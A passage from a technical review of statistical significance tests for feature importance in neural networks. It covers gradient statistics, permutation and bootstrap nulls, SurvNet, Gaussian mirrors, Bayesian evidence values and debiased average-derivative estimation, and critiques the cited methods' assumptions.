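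A fixed bound on the Sobolev norm of the rescaled error hₙ would exclude such ripples. Horel and Giesecke assume that fn and f0 each have a norm of at most B, so their difference has a norm of at most 2B. But hₙ is that difference multiplied by rₙ, so the assumption only limits its norm to 2B·rₙ, which grows with the sample size. The convergence rate does not provide a fixed bound, since it also concerns function values rather than derivatives. The derivative bound of Shen and colleagues does not provide one either, because it applies to the network before the error is multiplied by rₙ.

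The assumptions do imply a weaker result, that the mean squared slope of fn − f0 is at most of order rₙ^(−2+2/s). This follows from a standard inequality between a function, its slope and its higher derivatives. With eight features, s is 6 and the exponent is −5/3. The gradient statistic of an irrelevant feature therefore approaches zero, and in large samples the feature ranks reliably below the relevant ones. But a critical value for the statistic multiplied by rₙ² requires an exponent of −2. With −5/3, the rescaled statistic could still grow like rₙ^(1/3).

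Training with squared error does not in general control the network's slopes, because squared error depends only on the network's values at the data points. A penalty on the slopes or higher derivatives would help, and a penalty on large weights may do so indirectly. Either penalty would require a new derivation of the limit, because the fitted network would no longer maximise the criterion in the theorem.

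### An unknown B

Even if both objections were answered, the analyst would still need to choose a value for B. Because the critical value is proportional to B², setting B too low can produce false positives, and setting it too high makes the test miss real effects.

Data can show that the norm of f0 is at least a certain size, but they can't rule out a much larger norm. Suppose the simulated f0 also contained a ripple in X₁ with ten cycles between −1 and 1 and a height of 0.00001. This height is a thousandth of the standard deviation of the errors, too small to detect even with 100,000 samples. But the ripple's sixth derivative is so large that it would raise the norm of f0 from 25 to about 6,800 and the theoretical critical value about 74,000-fold.

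The norm also includes the average squared value of the function itself, so adding 100 to every outcome in the simulation would raise the norm from about 25 to 113. The threshold would become about twenty times higher, although no derivative of f0 would change.

Horel and Giesecke set the scale of the threshold directly from the scores of columns of random numbers, so their test doesn't require a value for B. Whether the test is valid then depends on whether a random column gets the same spurious slope as a real but irrelevant feature would.

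## Null distributions from weights, resampling and artificial features

Adding random columns is one way to estimate how large a gradient score can get by chance. An older approach starts from the uncertainty in the network's weights. Others retrain the network on shuffled data or examine many networks that fit the data about equally well. None of these methods needs the Sobolev bound B, but each makes its own assumption about the network or about how an irrelevant feature behaves.

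### From uncertain weights to an uncertain gradient

In 1989 the econometrician Halbert White treated a neural network as an ordinary non-linear regression. He fixed the number of hidden units K in advance and showed that, under certain conditions, the fitted weights are approximately normal in large samples. If θ̂ is the list of all fitted weights and θ* is the list that would predict best in the population, then

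√n(θ̂ − θ*) ⇒ N(0, C).

An analyst can estimate the covariance matrix C from the first and second derivatives of the loss, much as software computes standard errors for a linear regression.

A network with one hidden layer ignores feature j if the K weights aₖⱼ connecting it to the hidden units are all zero. White's result leads to a chi-square test of that hypothesis with K degrees of freedom, and to a null distribution for the gradient statistic. The network's derivative is a weighted sum of these K weights, so its average square is a sum of their squares and products. When the true weights are zero, the fitted ones are normal errors of order 1/√n, and n times the gradient statistic approaches a mixture of K chi-squares, as it did for the polynomials. The limit depends on the error variance, as it should, and the analyst trains only one network.

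The test requires the correct number of hidden units, K. If K is too small, θ* describes the best network of that size rather than f0, so the test may be about the wrong function. If K is too large, some units are redundant and the normal approximation fails.

### Redundant hidden units

Suppose that f0 is constant and the network has a single hidden unit,

f(x) = b₀ + bψ(c + ax).

If b is zero, a and c have no effect on the predictions, so their estimates have no true values to approach. If a is zero, the unit outputs a constant, and b can take any value as long as b₀ compensates. Statisticians call such weights "not identified". The formula for C then fails because it requires inverting a singular matrix.

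Redundant units also make false positives more likely. With a and c fixed, the hidden unit is one particular curve, and adding it to the model reduces the squared error by roughly σ² times a χ²₁ variable. But training searches over many curves and keeps the one that best fits the errors. With ten unrelated curves to choose from, the 95% point of the largest χ² value would be about 7.8 instead of 3.84, and a test that still used 3.84 would reject 40% of the time. A unit that the network needs only for floor area becomes redundant when floor area has no effect, so the problem can arise simply because the null hypothesis is true.

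One response is to restrict the weights until they are identified. In *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks*, Tan, Liu and Lin (2026) multiply the features by a learned matrix before they enter the network. If a column is zero, the corresponding feature has no effect on the network's output. Later layers can undo a rescaling or mixing of the matrix's rows, so Tan and colleagues fix the length and sign of each row and restrict the matrix's singular values. They then prove that the estimated matrix is approximately normal and test each column of these weights, rather than the gradients, with a chi-square statistic.

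Their theorem requires the number of rows times the number of selected features to be small compared with the sample size. In their application to Alzheimer's disease, that product averaged about 19,000 and the sample had 295 people, so the theorem does not support the p-values they report for individual genes.

### Bootstrapping a derivative

Resampling replaces the formula for C with repeated fitting. In the basic bootstrap, the analyst repeatedly draws n rows from the data at random with replacement, refits the model to them and recomputes the statistic. In *Statistical Inference, the Bootstrap, and Neural-Network Modeling*, White and Racine (2001) used resampling to test whether a network input, or a group of inputs, is irrelevant. They found that the tests had reasonable size and power in a small simulation, and applied them to foreign exchange rates.

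Jeffrey Racine had already developed a derivative-based test for kernel regression, which estimates f0(x) by averaging the outcomes of nearby samples. *Consistent Significance Testing for Nonparametric Regression* (Racine, 1997) uses a "nested pivotal" bootstrap, in which an inner round of resampling estimates the standard error of the statistic and an outer round estimates the distribution of the statistic divided by that standard error. As with the t ratio, the division removes much of the dependence on unknowns such as the error variance. But with 500 outer draws and 50 inner draws for each, the analyst has to fit the model 25,000 times. Kernel regression needs no iterative training, but for a network that trains in one minute, that many fits would take 17 days.

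A bootstrap test must also impose the null hypothesis. Resampling the original rows shows how the statistic varies around its estimated value, but a p-value requires its distribution when the feature does not matter. This matters especially for a squared gradient, whose estimate is positive even for an irrelevant feature. Suppose the feature is irrelevant and the gradient statistic is a sum of 25 squared estimation errors, each error with variance 1. Resampling adds a second error of the same size to each of the first, so the bootstrap values average about 50, with a standard deviation of about 12. Zero is then about four standard deviations below the bootstrap average, which makes the irrelevant feature appear significant.

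This bias may explain a result in Liu, Li and colleagues (2024). *Full Bayesian Significance Testing for Neural Networks* simulated data with 50 relevant and 50 irrelevant features. A bootstrap baseline estimated the mean and variance of the test statistic, then applied a normal test. At the 5% level it found 98% of the relevant features, but only 54% of the features it selected were relevant. It must have selected about 42 of the 50 irrelevant features, a false positive rate of over 80%.

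### Shuffling one column and retraining

Mandel and Barnett impose the null hypothesis by permutation. To test whether feature j has any association with the outcome, they proceed as follows:

1. Train a network on the original data and compute the gradient statistic for feature j.
2. Shuffle the values of feature j among the samples, leaving the outcome and every other feature in place.
3. Train a new network on the shuffled data and compute its gradient statistic for the same feature.
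4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled statistics that are at least as large as the original one.

Each network retrained in step 3 can use the shuffled column to fit the errors, so the shuffled statistics include the resulting spurious slopes.

If feature j is irrelevant and independent of the other features, the original column is itself just one random ordering of its values. Its statistic is then equally likely to have any rank among the shuffled ones, provided that the analyst trains all the networks in the same way. This holds at any sample size and for any architecture, with no smoothness condition and no need to find the best possible weights. For strict validity, the analyst should count the original data as one of the orderings and compute

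p = (1 + number of shuffled statistics at least as large) / (1 + number of shuffles).

With the added ones, the smallest possible p-value from 500 shuffles is about 0.002. Mandel and Barnett omit them, so their formula can return zero, and they report several results as p < 0.001. Their larger p-values are all multiples of 0.002, which suggests they used 500 shuffles. If so, including the added ones would change the results reported as p < 0.001 to about 0.002. This makes almost no difference at the 5% level.

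The amount of computation grows with the number of features. Testing all 68 features in the house-price model with 500 shuffles each would require training 34,000 networks. Mandel and Barnett acknowledge that the test is impractical for very large networks.

### Testing for a straight line

An association test cannot distinguish a straight-line effect from a curved one, so Mandel and Barnett use a second test for linearity. Its null hypothesis is that the derivative with respect to feature j is constant, zero or otherwise. They subtract the average derivative from the derivative at each sample, fit a smooth curve to the differences and use the mean of the curve's squared coefficients as the test statistic. If the effect is linear, the differences scatter around zero and the curve is nearly flat.

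To build the null distribution for this test, Mandel and Barnett fit a generalized additive model, which is a sum of smooth curves, one per feature. They force the curve for feature j to be a straight line. They then shuffle this model's residuals among the samples, add them to its predictions to create a new outcome, and train a new network on the original features and the new outcome. Shuffling feature j itself would give the wrong null distribution, because it would remove the feature's straight-line effect as well as any curvature.

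In the earlier 500-sample simulation, this test rejected linearity for the one linear effect in 5% of 300 data sets, and for the quadratic and cubic effects in all of them. An additive model has no interactions unless the analyst adds them, so interaction effects can end up in the residuals, where the shuffling turns them into noise.

A feature with no effect also passes the linearity test because its slope is constant at zero, so only the association test can show whether a linear effect exists.

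### Size and power with independent features

Mandel and Barnett compared their association test with a linear t-test and an additive model on 500 data sets, each with 500 samples and four independent features. When all the effects were linear, the three methods had similar power, though the two simpler ones were slightly ahead for weak effects. When the effects were smooth curves, the t-test lost much of its power, while the network and the additive model kept theirs. The network clearly outperformed both when the outcome depended on products of features that switched on or off depending on the product's sign.

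With a one-layer network, the test rejected true null hypotheses in 3.0% of data sets for straight-line effects and 2.6% for smooth ones. The rates with a two-layer network were 5.6% and 2.4%. A test with a true rate of 5% would usually reject in between 3.1% and 6.9% of 500 data sets, so the test appears somewhat conservative. One possible reason is that Mandel and Barnett chose the network size, learning rate and penalty by validation error. If they did this only on the original data, they treated the original and shuffled data slightly differently.

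They also report a size of 2.8% for the setting with products, but this figure is questionable. The formula contains terms in X₃X₄ and X₄X₁. To make X₄ irrelevant, they set the coefficient of X₄X₁ to zero but leave that of X₃X₄ at 0.18. In the formula as printed, X₄ therefore still affects the outcome, so the null hypothesis is false. Either the formula contains a misprint or the test almost never detected a real effect.

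In data from 2,890 people, 1,760 of whom had Parkinson's disease, the association test gave significant results for two of three genes with suspected links to the disease (p < 0.001 and p = 0.010). The third gene (p = 0.086) and two comparison genes (p = 0.756 and p = 0.410) were not significant. A linear model and an additive model led to the same decisions at the 5% level, so these data did not show an advantage for the network.

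### Correlated features

Shuffling a column breaks its relation to the outcome, but also its relations to the other features. If floor area and number of bedrooms rise together, the shuffled data contain large houses with one bedroom and small flats with seven. The permutation therefore simulates data in which feature j is both irrelevant and independent of everything else, whereas the zero-gradient null requires only that it be irrelevant.

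Mandel and Barnett measured the effect of this mismatch. They simulated eight features, one of them irrelevant, and took the correlations from real data on concussion symptoms. The test rejected the true null hypothesis in 5% of data sets when the features were independent, 9% when their correlations averaged 0.13 in magnitude, and 32% when they averaged 0.60. Mandel and Barnett recommend the test only when it is reasonable to assume the features are nearly independent.

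Linear regression shows why the error rate rises. If the other features explain a share R² of the variance of feature j, the estimated slope of feature j has variance proportional to 1/(1 − R²). A shuffled column has an R² near zero. If feature j is irrelevant and has R² = 0.5, its squared slope is on average twice that of its shuffled copies, and a nominal 5% test rejects the null hypothesis about 17% of the time.

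A penalty on large weights adds a second problem, because it tends to spread an effect over correlated features. Suppose only one of two features matters, their correlation is 0.6, and an analyst fits a linear model with a penalty on squared coefficients one-tenth as strong as the features' variance. Even with unlimited data, the irrelevant feature gets a slope about 7% as large as the relevant one's true slope, while a shuffled copy of the irrelevant feature gets a slope of zero. As long as the penalty keeps the same relative strength, more data make the false positive more certain.

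Permuting residuals, as in the linearity test, preserves the correlations between features. An analyst could adapt this method to the association test by leaving feature j out of the additive model, but the test would then rely on that model. Another way to preserve the correlations is to draw new values of feature j from its distribution given the other features, which requires knowing that distribution.

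### Adding artificial features

Instead of shuffling each feature in turn, an analyst can add many artificial features to the data at once and train a single network on all of them. Given m artificial columns, a natural p-value for a real feature is

p = (1 + number of artificial scores at least as large) / (m + 1).

Like the permutation p-value, a test against artificial features is valid if an irrelevant real feature is interchangeable with the artificial ones. Columns of independent random numbers therefore have the same weakness as shuffled columns when the real features are correlated.

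Most work on artificial features in networks aims at a different kind of error control. Song and Li (2019), in *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks*, describe a procedure called SurvNet, which controls the false discovery rate. This rate is the expected value of

(number of irrelevant features selected) / (number of features selected),

with the ratio counted as zero if the procedure selects nothing.

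The size of a test concerns the share of irrelevant features that it selects. It can be very different from the false discovery rate, which concerns the share of selected features that are irrelevant. In a data set with 784 features of which 64 matter, a 5% test of each feature would select about 36 of the 720 irrelevant ones. Even if it also found all 64 relevant features, 36% of its selections would be wrong.

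A false discovery rate of 10% is also weak evidence about any particular feature. A list of 90 obvious features and 10 doubtful ones could meet the target even if all the doubtful ones were irrelevant. A lender who must justify using one fact about an applicant therefore needs something closer to a p-value. A biologist who screens a thousand genes for further study may care more about the share of false leads. Given valid p-values, researchers can select features with a controlled false discovery rate, for instance by the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, but they can't recover p-values from a list of selected features.

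### SurvNet

SurvNet scores a feature by the average squared derivative of the loss, not of the prediction. For squared error, the derivative of the loss is the residual times the derivative of the network, up to a constant factor, so the score gives more weight to samples that the network predicts badly. Song and Li chose the loss because it is a single number even when a network has several outputs, as in classification.

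The procedure begins with p real features and adds q artificial ones, whose values it draws at random from the entries of the original data. After training, it removes the features with the lowest scores, real or artificial, and continues training with the rest. Suppose r features remain, of which r₀ are artificial. The share of artificial features that have survived is r₀/q, and if irrelevant real features survive at the same rate, at most about p·r₀/q of them remain. The estimated false discovery rate is therefore

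(p·r₀/q) / (r − r₀).

If SurvNet starts with equal numbers of real and artificial features, and 70 real and 7 artificial ones survive, the estimate is 10%. SurvNet removes many features at first, fewer as the estimate approaches the target, and stops when the estimate reaches it. With 784 features of each kind and a target of 10%, the first step removes 706 of the 1,568 inputs at the most aggressive setting.

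Song and Li simulated four kinds of data, 25 times each, with 784 features of which 64 were relevant. The target was 10%.

| Simulated data | Relevant features kept, out of 64 | Actual false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes with different means, independent features | 61.9 | 10.5% |
| The same, with correlated image pixels | 59.4 | 10.7% |
| Two classes with different variances | 23.0 | 11.4% |
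| Regression with curves and interactions | 64.0 | 9.7% |

The rates are close to the target, and SurvNet trained far fewer networks than a permutation test would. But these are simulation results, and the argument for the formula depends on irrelevant real features surviving as often as artificial ones.

The simulation with correlated pixels is a weaker check of that assumption than it looks. Song and Li took images of the digit zero, assigned them to two classes at random and shifted 64 pixels in one class. They counted every other pixel as irrelevant. But a pixel next to a shifted one helps to identify the class, because it indicates how bright the shifted pixel would have been without the shift. It therefore carries information about the class even given all the other pixels, so the zero-gradient null is false for it. Some of the discoveries they counted as false may have been correct.

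SurvNet's selections also vary from run to run. When Song and Li applied it 25 times to images of the digits four and nine, it selected 114 pixels on average, and any two runs agreed on about 77% of their selections. Keeping the artificial features fixed raised the agreement only to 79%, so most of the variation came from training the network.

### Mirrored features

The neural Gaussian mirror is designed to cope with correlation. Xing, Gui and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Gaussian Mirror for Controlled Feature Selection in Neural Networks*, replace feature j with two noisy copies,

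Xⱼ + cZ and Xⱼ − cZ,

where Z is a column of standard normal random numbers. If the feature matters, the fitted model should give both copies similar coefficients, so that the noise cancels. If it doesn't matter, the model has no reason to prefer cancellation.

In a linear regression, let β⁺ and β⁻ be the coefficients of the two copies. The mirror statistic is

M = |β⁺ + β⁻| − |β⁺ − β⁻|.

The model effectively gives Xⱼ the coefficient β⁺ + β⁻ and the added noise cZ the coefficient β⁺ − β⁻. A large positive M therefore means that the model gives much more weight to the real feature than to the noise.

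Xing and colleagues make the comparison fair by choosing c so that the two copies are uncorrelated given the other features. In the linear case, this makes c² equal to the variance of Xⱼ given the other features. With normal errors, the coefficients of an irrelevant feature and of its artificial noise then have equal variance, and M is as likely to exceed any value t as to fall below −t. A shuffled column, by contrast, keeps the feature's full variance, so its spurious slope is too small. The number of features with M below −t estimates the number of irrelevant features with M above t. Dividing this estimate by the total number of features with M above t estimates the false discovery proportion. Under weak dependence between the statistics, this controls the false discovery rate in the limit of many features.

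For networks, Xing and colleagues replace the correlation with a measure of general dependence and choose c to minimise it. The analyst can train a separate network for each feature. To save time, *Controlling False Discovery Rate Using Gaussian Mirrors* (2019) suggests creating mirrored copies of many features at once. The symmetry theorem covers only the linear case, but Xing and colleagues report that the network version also controls the error rate in simulations, even with highly correlated features.

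The network version multiplies the weights along each path from an input to the output and adds up the products, which for one hidden layer gives Σₖ bₖaₖⱼ. This is the derivative without the slopes of the activation functions, so it isn't the gradient statistic either. Two hidden units with input weights a and −a and the same output weight can together form a U-shaped curve, like the effect of X₁ in Horel and Giesecke's simulation, but their path products cancel. The measure can therefore miss effects that a squared gradient would detect.

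### A posterior for the squared gradient

In a Bayesian neural network, the analyst chooses a prior distribution for the weights and combines it with the data to obtain a posterior distribution. Each draw from the posterior is a network with its own gradient statistic, so many draws give a posterior distribution for the statistic. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of that distribution.

Such an interval does not automatically limit false positives. If f0 were drawn from the analyst's prior, 95% credible intervals would cover the truth 95% of the time on average, but a valid test must control its error for every f0 that satisfies the null hypothesis. A Bernstein–von Mises theorem can justify using the interval for a test. It states that, in large samples, the posterior of a quantity is approximately normal, with a centre and spread that match those of a good conventional estimate. Credible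 intervals then also serve as confidence intervals, and the choice of prior no longer affects them.

In *Variable Selection with Rigorous Uncertainty Quantification using Deep Bayesian Neural Networks*, Liu (2019) proves a theorem of this kind for the mean squared derivative of a deep network. The assumptions include normal errors with known variance, a network family that contains f0 or comes very close to it, and a width that grows more slowly than √n. Since a squared gradient is always positive, its credible interval could never include zero, so Liu first subtracts an estimate of the upward bias and then selects a feature if the corrected interval excludes zero.

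The theorem does not calibrate this rule for irrelevant features. In Liu's formula, the variance of the limiting normal distribution is proportional to the squared size of a function computed from the slope of f0. Under the zero-gradient null, that slope is zero everywhere, so the variance is zero too. The theorem then shows only that the corrected statistic shrinks faster than 1/√n, not how often an interval of that smaller size excludes zero.

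In a linear regression with a flat prior, known error variance and a true slope of zero, the squared slope minus its average bias has a 95% credible interval that excludes zero only about 0.07% of the time. The rate is about the same for a sum of many squared slopes with equal variances. The correction makes the test very conservative in this example, so weak effects would be hard to detect.

In simulations with five relevant features among 200, the method did better than most alternatives. With 500 samples, its F1 score, which combines the share of selections that are correct with the share of relevant features found, was 0.92, compared with 0.70 for a random-forest test. But this score could come from about one false selection per data set or from missing relevant features, so it does not determine the size of the test. Liu also notes that sampling from the posterior can be infeasible for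 large data sets.

### Evidence values

Full Bayesian Significance Testing replaces the interval with a number between 0 and 1 that measures the evidence for the null hypothesis. In the network version by Liu and colleagues, the analyst starts from the posterior density of an importance measure. The evidence is one minus the posterior probability of all values where the density is higher than at zero. It is close to 1 if zero is near the peak of the density and close to 0 if zero is far out in a tail.

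For a normal posterior with mean m and standard deviation s, the evidence is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds |m|/s in magnitude, which is also the formula for a two-sided p-value. The evidence is approximately a valid p-value if m behaves like a conventional unbiased estimate and s like its standard error. Otherwise it does not have the same meaning as a p-value.

Liu and colleagues approximate the posterior with independent normal distributions for the weights, because the exact posterior is intractable. This tends to understate uncertainty when weights are correlated. If two weights have a posterior correlation of 0.9, the best independent approximation gives each only 19% of its true variance. A nominal 5% test of one of those weights would reject a true null hypothesis about 39% of the time.

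The gradient version of the method computes an evidence value for the signed derivative at each sample, then combines these values into an overall value, in practice by taking their median. A feature that matters for only 30% of houses could therefore have a high median and count as insignificant, even though the null hypothesis of zero gradient is false. Even if each evidence value were a valid p-value, their median would not generally be a valid p-value, although twice the median would be.

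On data simulated from Horel and Giesecke's formula, with an error standard deviation a hundred times theirs, the gradient version of the Bayesian test gave X₈ a median evidence of 0.637. It gave X₇, which has a real slope of 0.1, a value of 0.278, so it would have missed the effect at a cut-off of 0.05. The linear t-test gave X₇ a p-value below 0.001.

In the simulations with 50 relevant and 50 irrelevant features, the method classified every feature correctly in both data sets of 10,000 samples. With 1,000 samples, it found 84% of the relevant features, and 82% of the features it selected were relevant. This implies that it also selected about 9 of the 50 irrelevant features (18%). In the same data, the linear t-test found only 54% of the relevant features but selected only about 3 irrelevant ones.

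## Average derivatives and why the squared gradient is hard to test

The signed average derivative of f0,

θⱼ = E[∂f0(X)/∂xⱼ],

is easier to test than the squared one. With a suitable correction, its estimate is approximately normal in large samples, even when a flexible method such as a neural network supplies the estimate of f0. An analyst can then test θⱼ = 0 much as in linear regression. The same correction does not rescue the squared derivative, because the normal approximation breaks down exactly when the zero-gradient null is true.

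### Why the network's average slope is biased

The obvious estimate of θⱼ is the average slope of the fitted network, but this can be biased even when the network predicts well. Suppose there is a single feature x, which is standard normal, the true function is f0(x) = x, and the errors have variance 1. Suppose a penalty on large weights has flattened the fitted network slightly, to fn(x) = 0.95x. The mean squared distance between fn and f0 is only 0.0025, but the network's average slope is 0.95 instead of 1. With 10,000 samples, a good estimate of the true average slope has a standard error of about 0.01, so the network's value is five standard errors too low.

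Klyne and Shah (2023) warn in *Average partial effect estimation using double machine learning* that a method can predict well and still estimate derivatives arbitrarily badly. Even if the derivative estimates converged as fast as the predictions, their average would typically still be too biased for a test.

Integration by parts shows where the bias comes from. Write p(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ) for the density of feature j given the other features, and define the weight

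α(x) = −∂ log p(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ)/∂xⱼ.

For a standard normal feature that is independent of the others, α(x) is simply xⱼ. For any suitable function g,

E[∂g(X)/∂xⱼ] = E[α(X)g(X)],

provided that g times the density falls to zero at the edges of the feature's range. Taking g = fn − f0 gives the bias of the network's average slope, E[α(X)(fn(X) − f0(X))]. It is generally of the same order as the network's error, which shrinks more slowly than 1/√n.

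### Correcting the slope with the residuals

The residuals contain the information needed to remove this bias. At any given x, the residual Y − fn(X) is on average f0(x) − fn(x), so the average of α(X) times the residual estimates the bias with its sign reversed. Adding it gives the corrected estimate

(1/n) Σᵢ [∂fn(Xᵢ)/∂xⱼ + α̂(Xᵢ)(Yᵢ − fn(Xᵢ))],

where α̂ is an estimate of α. In the example, the residual is 0.05x plus an error, and its average product with α(x) = x is about 0.05. The correction therefore raises the estimate from 0.95 to about 1.

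The estimated weight will also be slightly wrong. If α̂(x) were 0.9x, the correction would be 0.045 and the estimate would come to 0.995. The remaining error of 0.005 is the product of the network's error, 0.05, and the weight's error, 0.1. In general, when independent data supply fn and α̂, the bias is

E[(α(X) − α̂(X))(fn(X) − f0(X))],

which is at most the product of the two root mean squared errors. For a normal approximation, that product must shrink faster than 1/√n. It is enough for each error to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), and a faster rate for one allows a slower rate for the other.

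This requirement is much weaker than estimating f0 at the rate 1/√n. According to Klyne and Shah, a good regression method can be expected to reach n^(−1/4) if f0 has somewhat more than half as many derivatives as features, so more than four for eight features. Farrell, Liang and Misra showed in *Deep Neural Networks for Estimation and Inference* (2018) that deep networks can also converge fast enough for this kind of inference when the target is sufficiently smooth.

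### Learning the weight

Estimating a conditional density and then differentiating its logarithm is difficult with more than a few features. Fortunately, an analyst can learn α without estimating the density. The mean squared error of a candidate weight a is

E[(a − α)²] = E[a²] − 2E[aα] + E[α²].

The last term does not depend on the candidate, and integration by parts turns E[aα] into E[∂a/∂xⱼ]. Minimising the average of

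a(X)² − 2 ∂a(X)/∂xⱼ

over the data therefore estimates α, although α appears nowhere in the formula. Chernozhukov, Newey and colleagues use this idea in *RieszNet and ForestRiesz* (2021), where one network learns the weight and the regression together. The name comes from the "Riesz representer", the mathematical term for a weight that turns an operation such as averaging a slope into an average of function values. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) points out that this view makes corrections possible even when no explicit formula for the weight is available.

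Klyne and Shah instead assume that feature j equals a mean plus a scale times noise, where the mean and scale depend on the other features but the noise does not. They estimate the mean and scale with two ordinary regressions and then only need to estimate the density of a single noise variable.

Unlike shuffling a column, the weight also accounts for correlation between features. For two standard normal features with correlation ρ, the weight for the first is (x₁ − ρx₂)/(1 − ρ²), and its variance is 1/(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.99 the variance is about 50, so the part of the standard error due to noise in the outcome is about seven times as large as with independent features. The estimate becomes less precise, but the extra variation does not count as evidence that the feature matters.

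### Cross-fitting

The correction fails if the analyst computes residuals on the training data. A network flexible enough to pass through every training point has no residuals left, so the correction would be zero however biased its slopes were. Cross-fitting avoids this without wasting data:

1. Divide the samples into five equal parts.
2. For each part, fit the network and the weight on the other four.
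3. For every sample in the part left out, compute the slope plus the weighted residual.
4. Average these n contributions to estimate θⱼ, and divide their standard deviation by √n to get the standard error.

Under conditions that Klyne and Shah set out, the estimate minus θⱼ is then approximately the average over the samples of

φ(X, Y) = ∂f0(X)/∂xⱼ − θⱼ + α(X)(Y − f0(X)).

A function like φ, which gives each sample's contribution to the estimation error, is called an influence function. It has mean zero, so by the central limit theorem the estimate is approximately normal with variance E[φ²]/n. An estimator generally can't achieve a lower large-sample variance without further assumptions about f0.

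Besides the condition on the product of the errors, the slopes of fn must converge to those of f0, although at no particular rate. Squared-error training does not guarantee this. Klyne and Shah smooth the fitted function by replacing each prediction with a weighted average of predictions at nearby values of xⱼ. This removes rapid ripples and gives usable slopes even for decision trees, whose predictions change in steps. They prove that, for a range of smoothing widths, the slopes converge and the predictions keep their original rate of convergence. The proof assumes limits on the curvature of f0 and on how quickly α can change.

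### Coverage in simulations

Klyne and Shah tested the method in 18 settings, combining three regression functions with six feature distributions. Most settings used 1,000 samples and ten features, and the rest used the recorded characteristics of 9,915 people. Over 1,000 repetitions of each setting, the nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true average slope at least 87% of the time, and close to 95% of the time in most settings. For a rival version with a simpler derivative and weight, this rate fell as low as 78%.

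A test that rejected any value outside the interval would therefore have had a size of up to 13%, or up to 22% for the rival method. Both are much lower than the 35% for Horel and Giesecke's series method, and the outcomes in these settings were far noisier. But Klyne and Shah used boosted decision trees for the regressions, so their results do not show how well the method works with neural networks.

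The choice of method also mattered on real data. For the average slope of net financial assets with respect to income, Klyne and Shah's estimate was 0.46, with a standard error of 0.03. Ordinary linear regression gave 0.93, and three other methods gave values from 0.27 to 0.86. All five estimates were clearly positive, so a test of θⱼ = 0 would have rejected the hypothesis with any of the methods.

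### Slopes that average to zero

A test of θⱼ = 0 has no power against effects whose slopes cancel. For f0(x) = x² with x uniform between −1 and 1, θⱼ is zero, so a valid 5% test rejects at most 5% of the time at any sample size.

Uniform features also cause a technical problem, because their density does not fall to zero at the edges and the integration by parts leaves extra terms. The average slope over this interval is

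[f0(1) − f0(−1)]/2,

so it depends on f0 at just two points, and few samples lie close to either. Klyne and Shah note that estimation at the rate 1/√n is impossible in such cases. Every feature in Horel and Giesecke's simulation has this kind of distribution, so the method would not apply directly even to X₇, whose slope is constant.

An analyst can avoid the edges by weighting the slope by a function w that is zero there, which changes the target to E[w(X) ∂f0(X)/∂xⱼ]. With w(x) = 1 − x², the weighted average slope is non-zero for a straight line but still zero for the parabola. With w(x) = x(1 − x²), it is 4/15 for the parabola but zero for the straight line. No single w detects every effect, but averaging the squared derivative does, at least when f0 is smooth and the data have no gaps.

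### The squared derivative's influence function

Let D stand for ∂f0/∂xⱼ, so that with population weights λⱼ = E[D²]. Adding a small function h to f0 changes λⱼ by approximately 2E[D ∂h/∂xⱼ]. Integration by parts turns this into

2E[(αD − ∂D/∂xⱼ)h].

The expression in front of h tells the analyst how to weight the residuals. Since ∂D/∂xⱼ is the second derivative of f0, the influence function of λⱼ is

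φ(X, Y) = D² − λⱼ + 2(αD − ∂²f0/∂xⱼ²)(Y − f0).

If the feature matters and the analyst can estimate everything accurately enough, this gives a normal confidence interval for λⱼ. Under the zero-gradient null, however, D is zero wherever data occur. Its derivative and λⱼ are also zero, so φ is zero for every sample. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) gives the influence function of the removal effect. This function is zero for the same reason when withholding the feature does not make predictions worse.

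When the influence function is zero, the estimate still has error, but the error is smaller than 1/√n and comes entirely from terms that the normal approximation leaves out. The first-order delta method failed for the squared gradient for the same reason, as did Liu's theorem for Bayesian networks.

The resulting test can reject a true null too rarely or too often. Suppose the null is true and the statistic is a sum of K squared coefficients, each with an independent normal estimation error of variance 1/n. The usual formula gives a standard error of 2√(statistic/n), so the statistic divided by its standard error is half the square root of a chi-square variable with K degrees of freedom. This ratio exceeds 1.96 in about 0.009% of samples when K = 1 and in about 93% when K = 25.

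Correcting the statistic with weighted residuals does not solve the problem. If α is known and the residuals come from fresh data, the corrected estimate averages

λⱼ − E[(∂fn/∂xⱼ − ∂f0/∂xⱼ)²].

Under the null, the original statistic is too high by the network's mean squared slope, and the corrected one is too low by the same amount. Away from the null, the bias is negligible only if the mean squared error of the slopes shrinks faster than 1/√n. For eight features, the bound from Horel and Giesecke's smoothness assumptions is of order rₙ^(−5/3), or about n^(−0.44), which is not quite fast enough. The signed average requires only that the slopes converge.

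### A test needs less than an interval

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, point out that when a true mean is close to zero, the squared sample mean follows neither its chi-square limit nor a normal one. They want a confidence interval for such squared quantities that is reliable at every true value and has length of order 1/n at zero and 1/√n elsewhere, but they know of none.

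Testing is easier because the analyst needs the distribution only under the null. *Inference under First-Order Degeneracy* (2026) considers the hypothesis θ₁² + θ₂² = 0 for two unknown numbers and notes that powerful tests with the correct large-sample size exist. This hypothesis is true exactly when both numbers are zero, which an analyst can test directly. Under the zero-gradient null, an entire function is zero, so a similar test has to deal with infinitely many numbers at once.

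A valid test can also help construct the confidence interval. *Estimation and Inference for Causal Explainability* (2025) proposes running a randomization test first, then reporting a normal interval if the test rejects and zero otherwise. This procedure works in large samples for any fixed effect that the test detects with probability approaching one as the sample grows, but it has no such guarantee for barely detectable effects. It also requires a valid test, which is missing for gradients.

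### Widening the interval

Verdinelli and Wasserman's own repair is to replace the standard error se with

√(se² + c²/n),

where c is a constant on the scale of the data. Under the null, the estimation error shrinks faster than 1/√n but the interval does not, so the interval almost always contains zero in large samples. In *Feature Importance* (2023), Verdinelli and Wasserman instead add a fixed multiple of 1/√n to each end. They describe both this and the alternative of adding random noise to the estimate as ad hoc.

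Widening the interval greatly reduces power. For a single coefficient β with 10,000 samples, an error variance of 1 and a standard normal feature, a t-test has a 50% chance of detecting a slope of about 0.02. With c = 1, the widened interval for β² has the same chance only if the slope is about 0.14, seven times as steep. This ratio grows with the sample size, because detecting a slope half as steep takes four times as much data with the t-test and about sixteen times as much with the widened interval.

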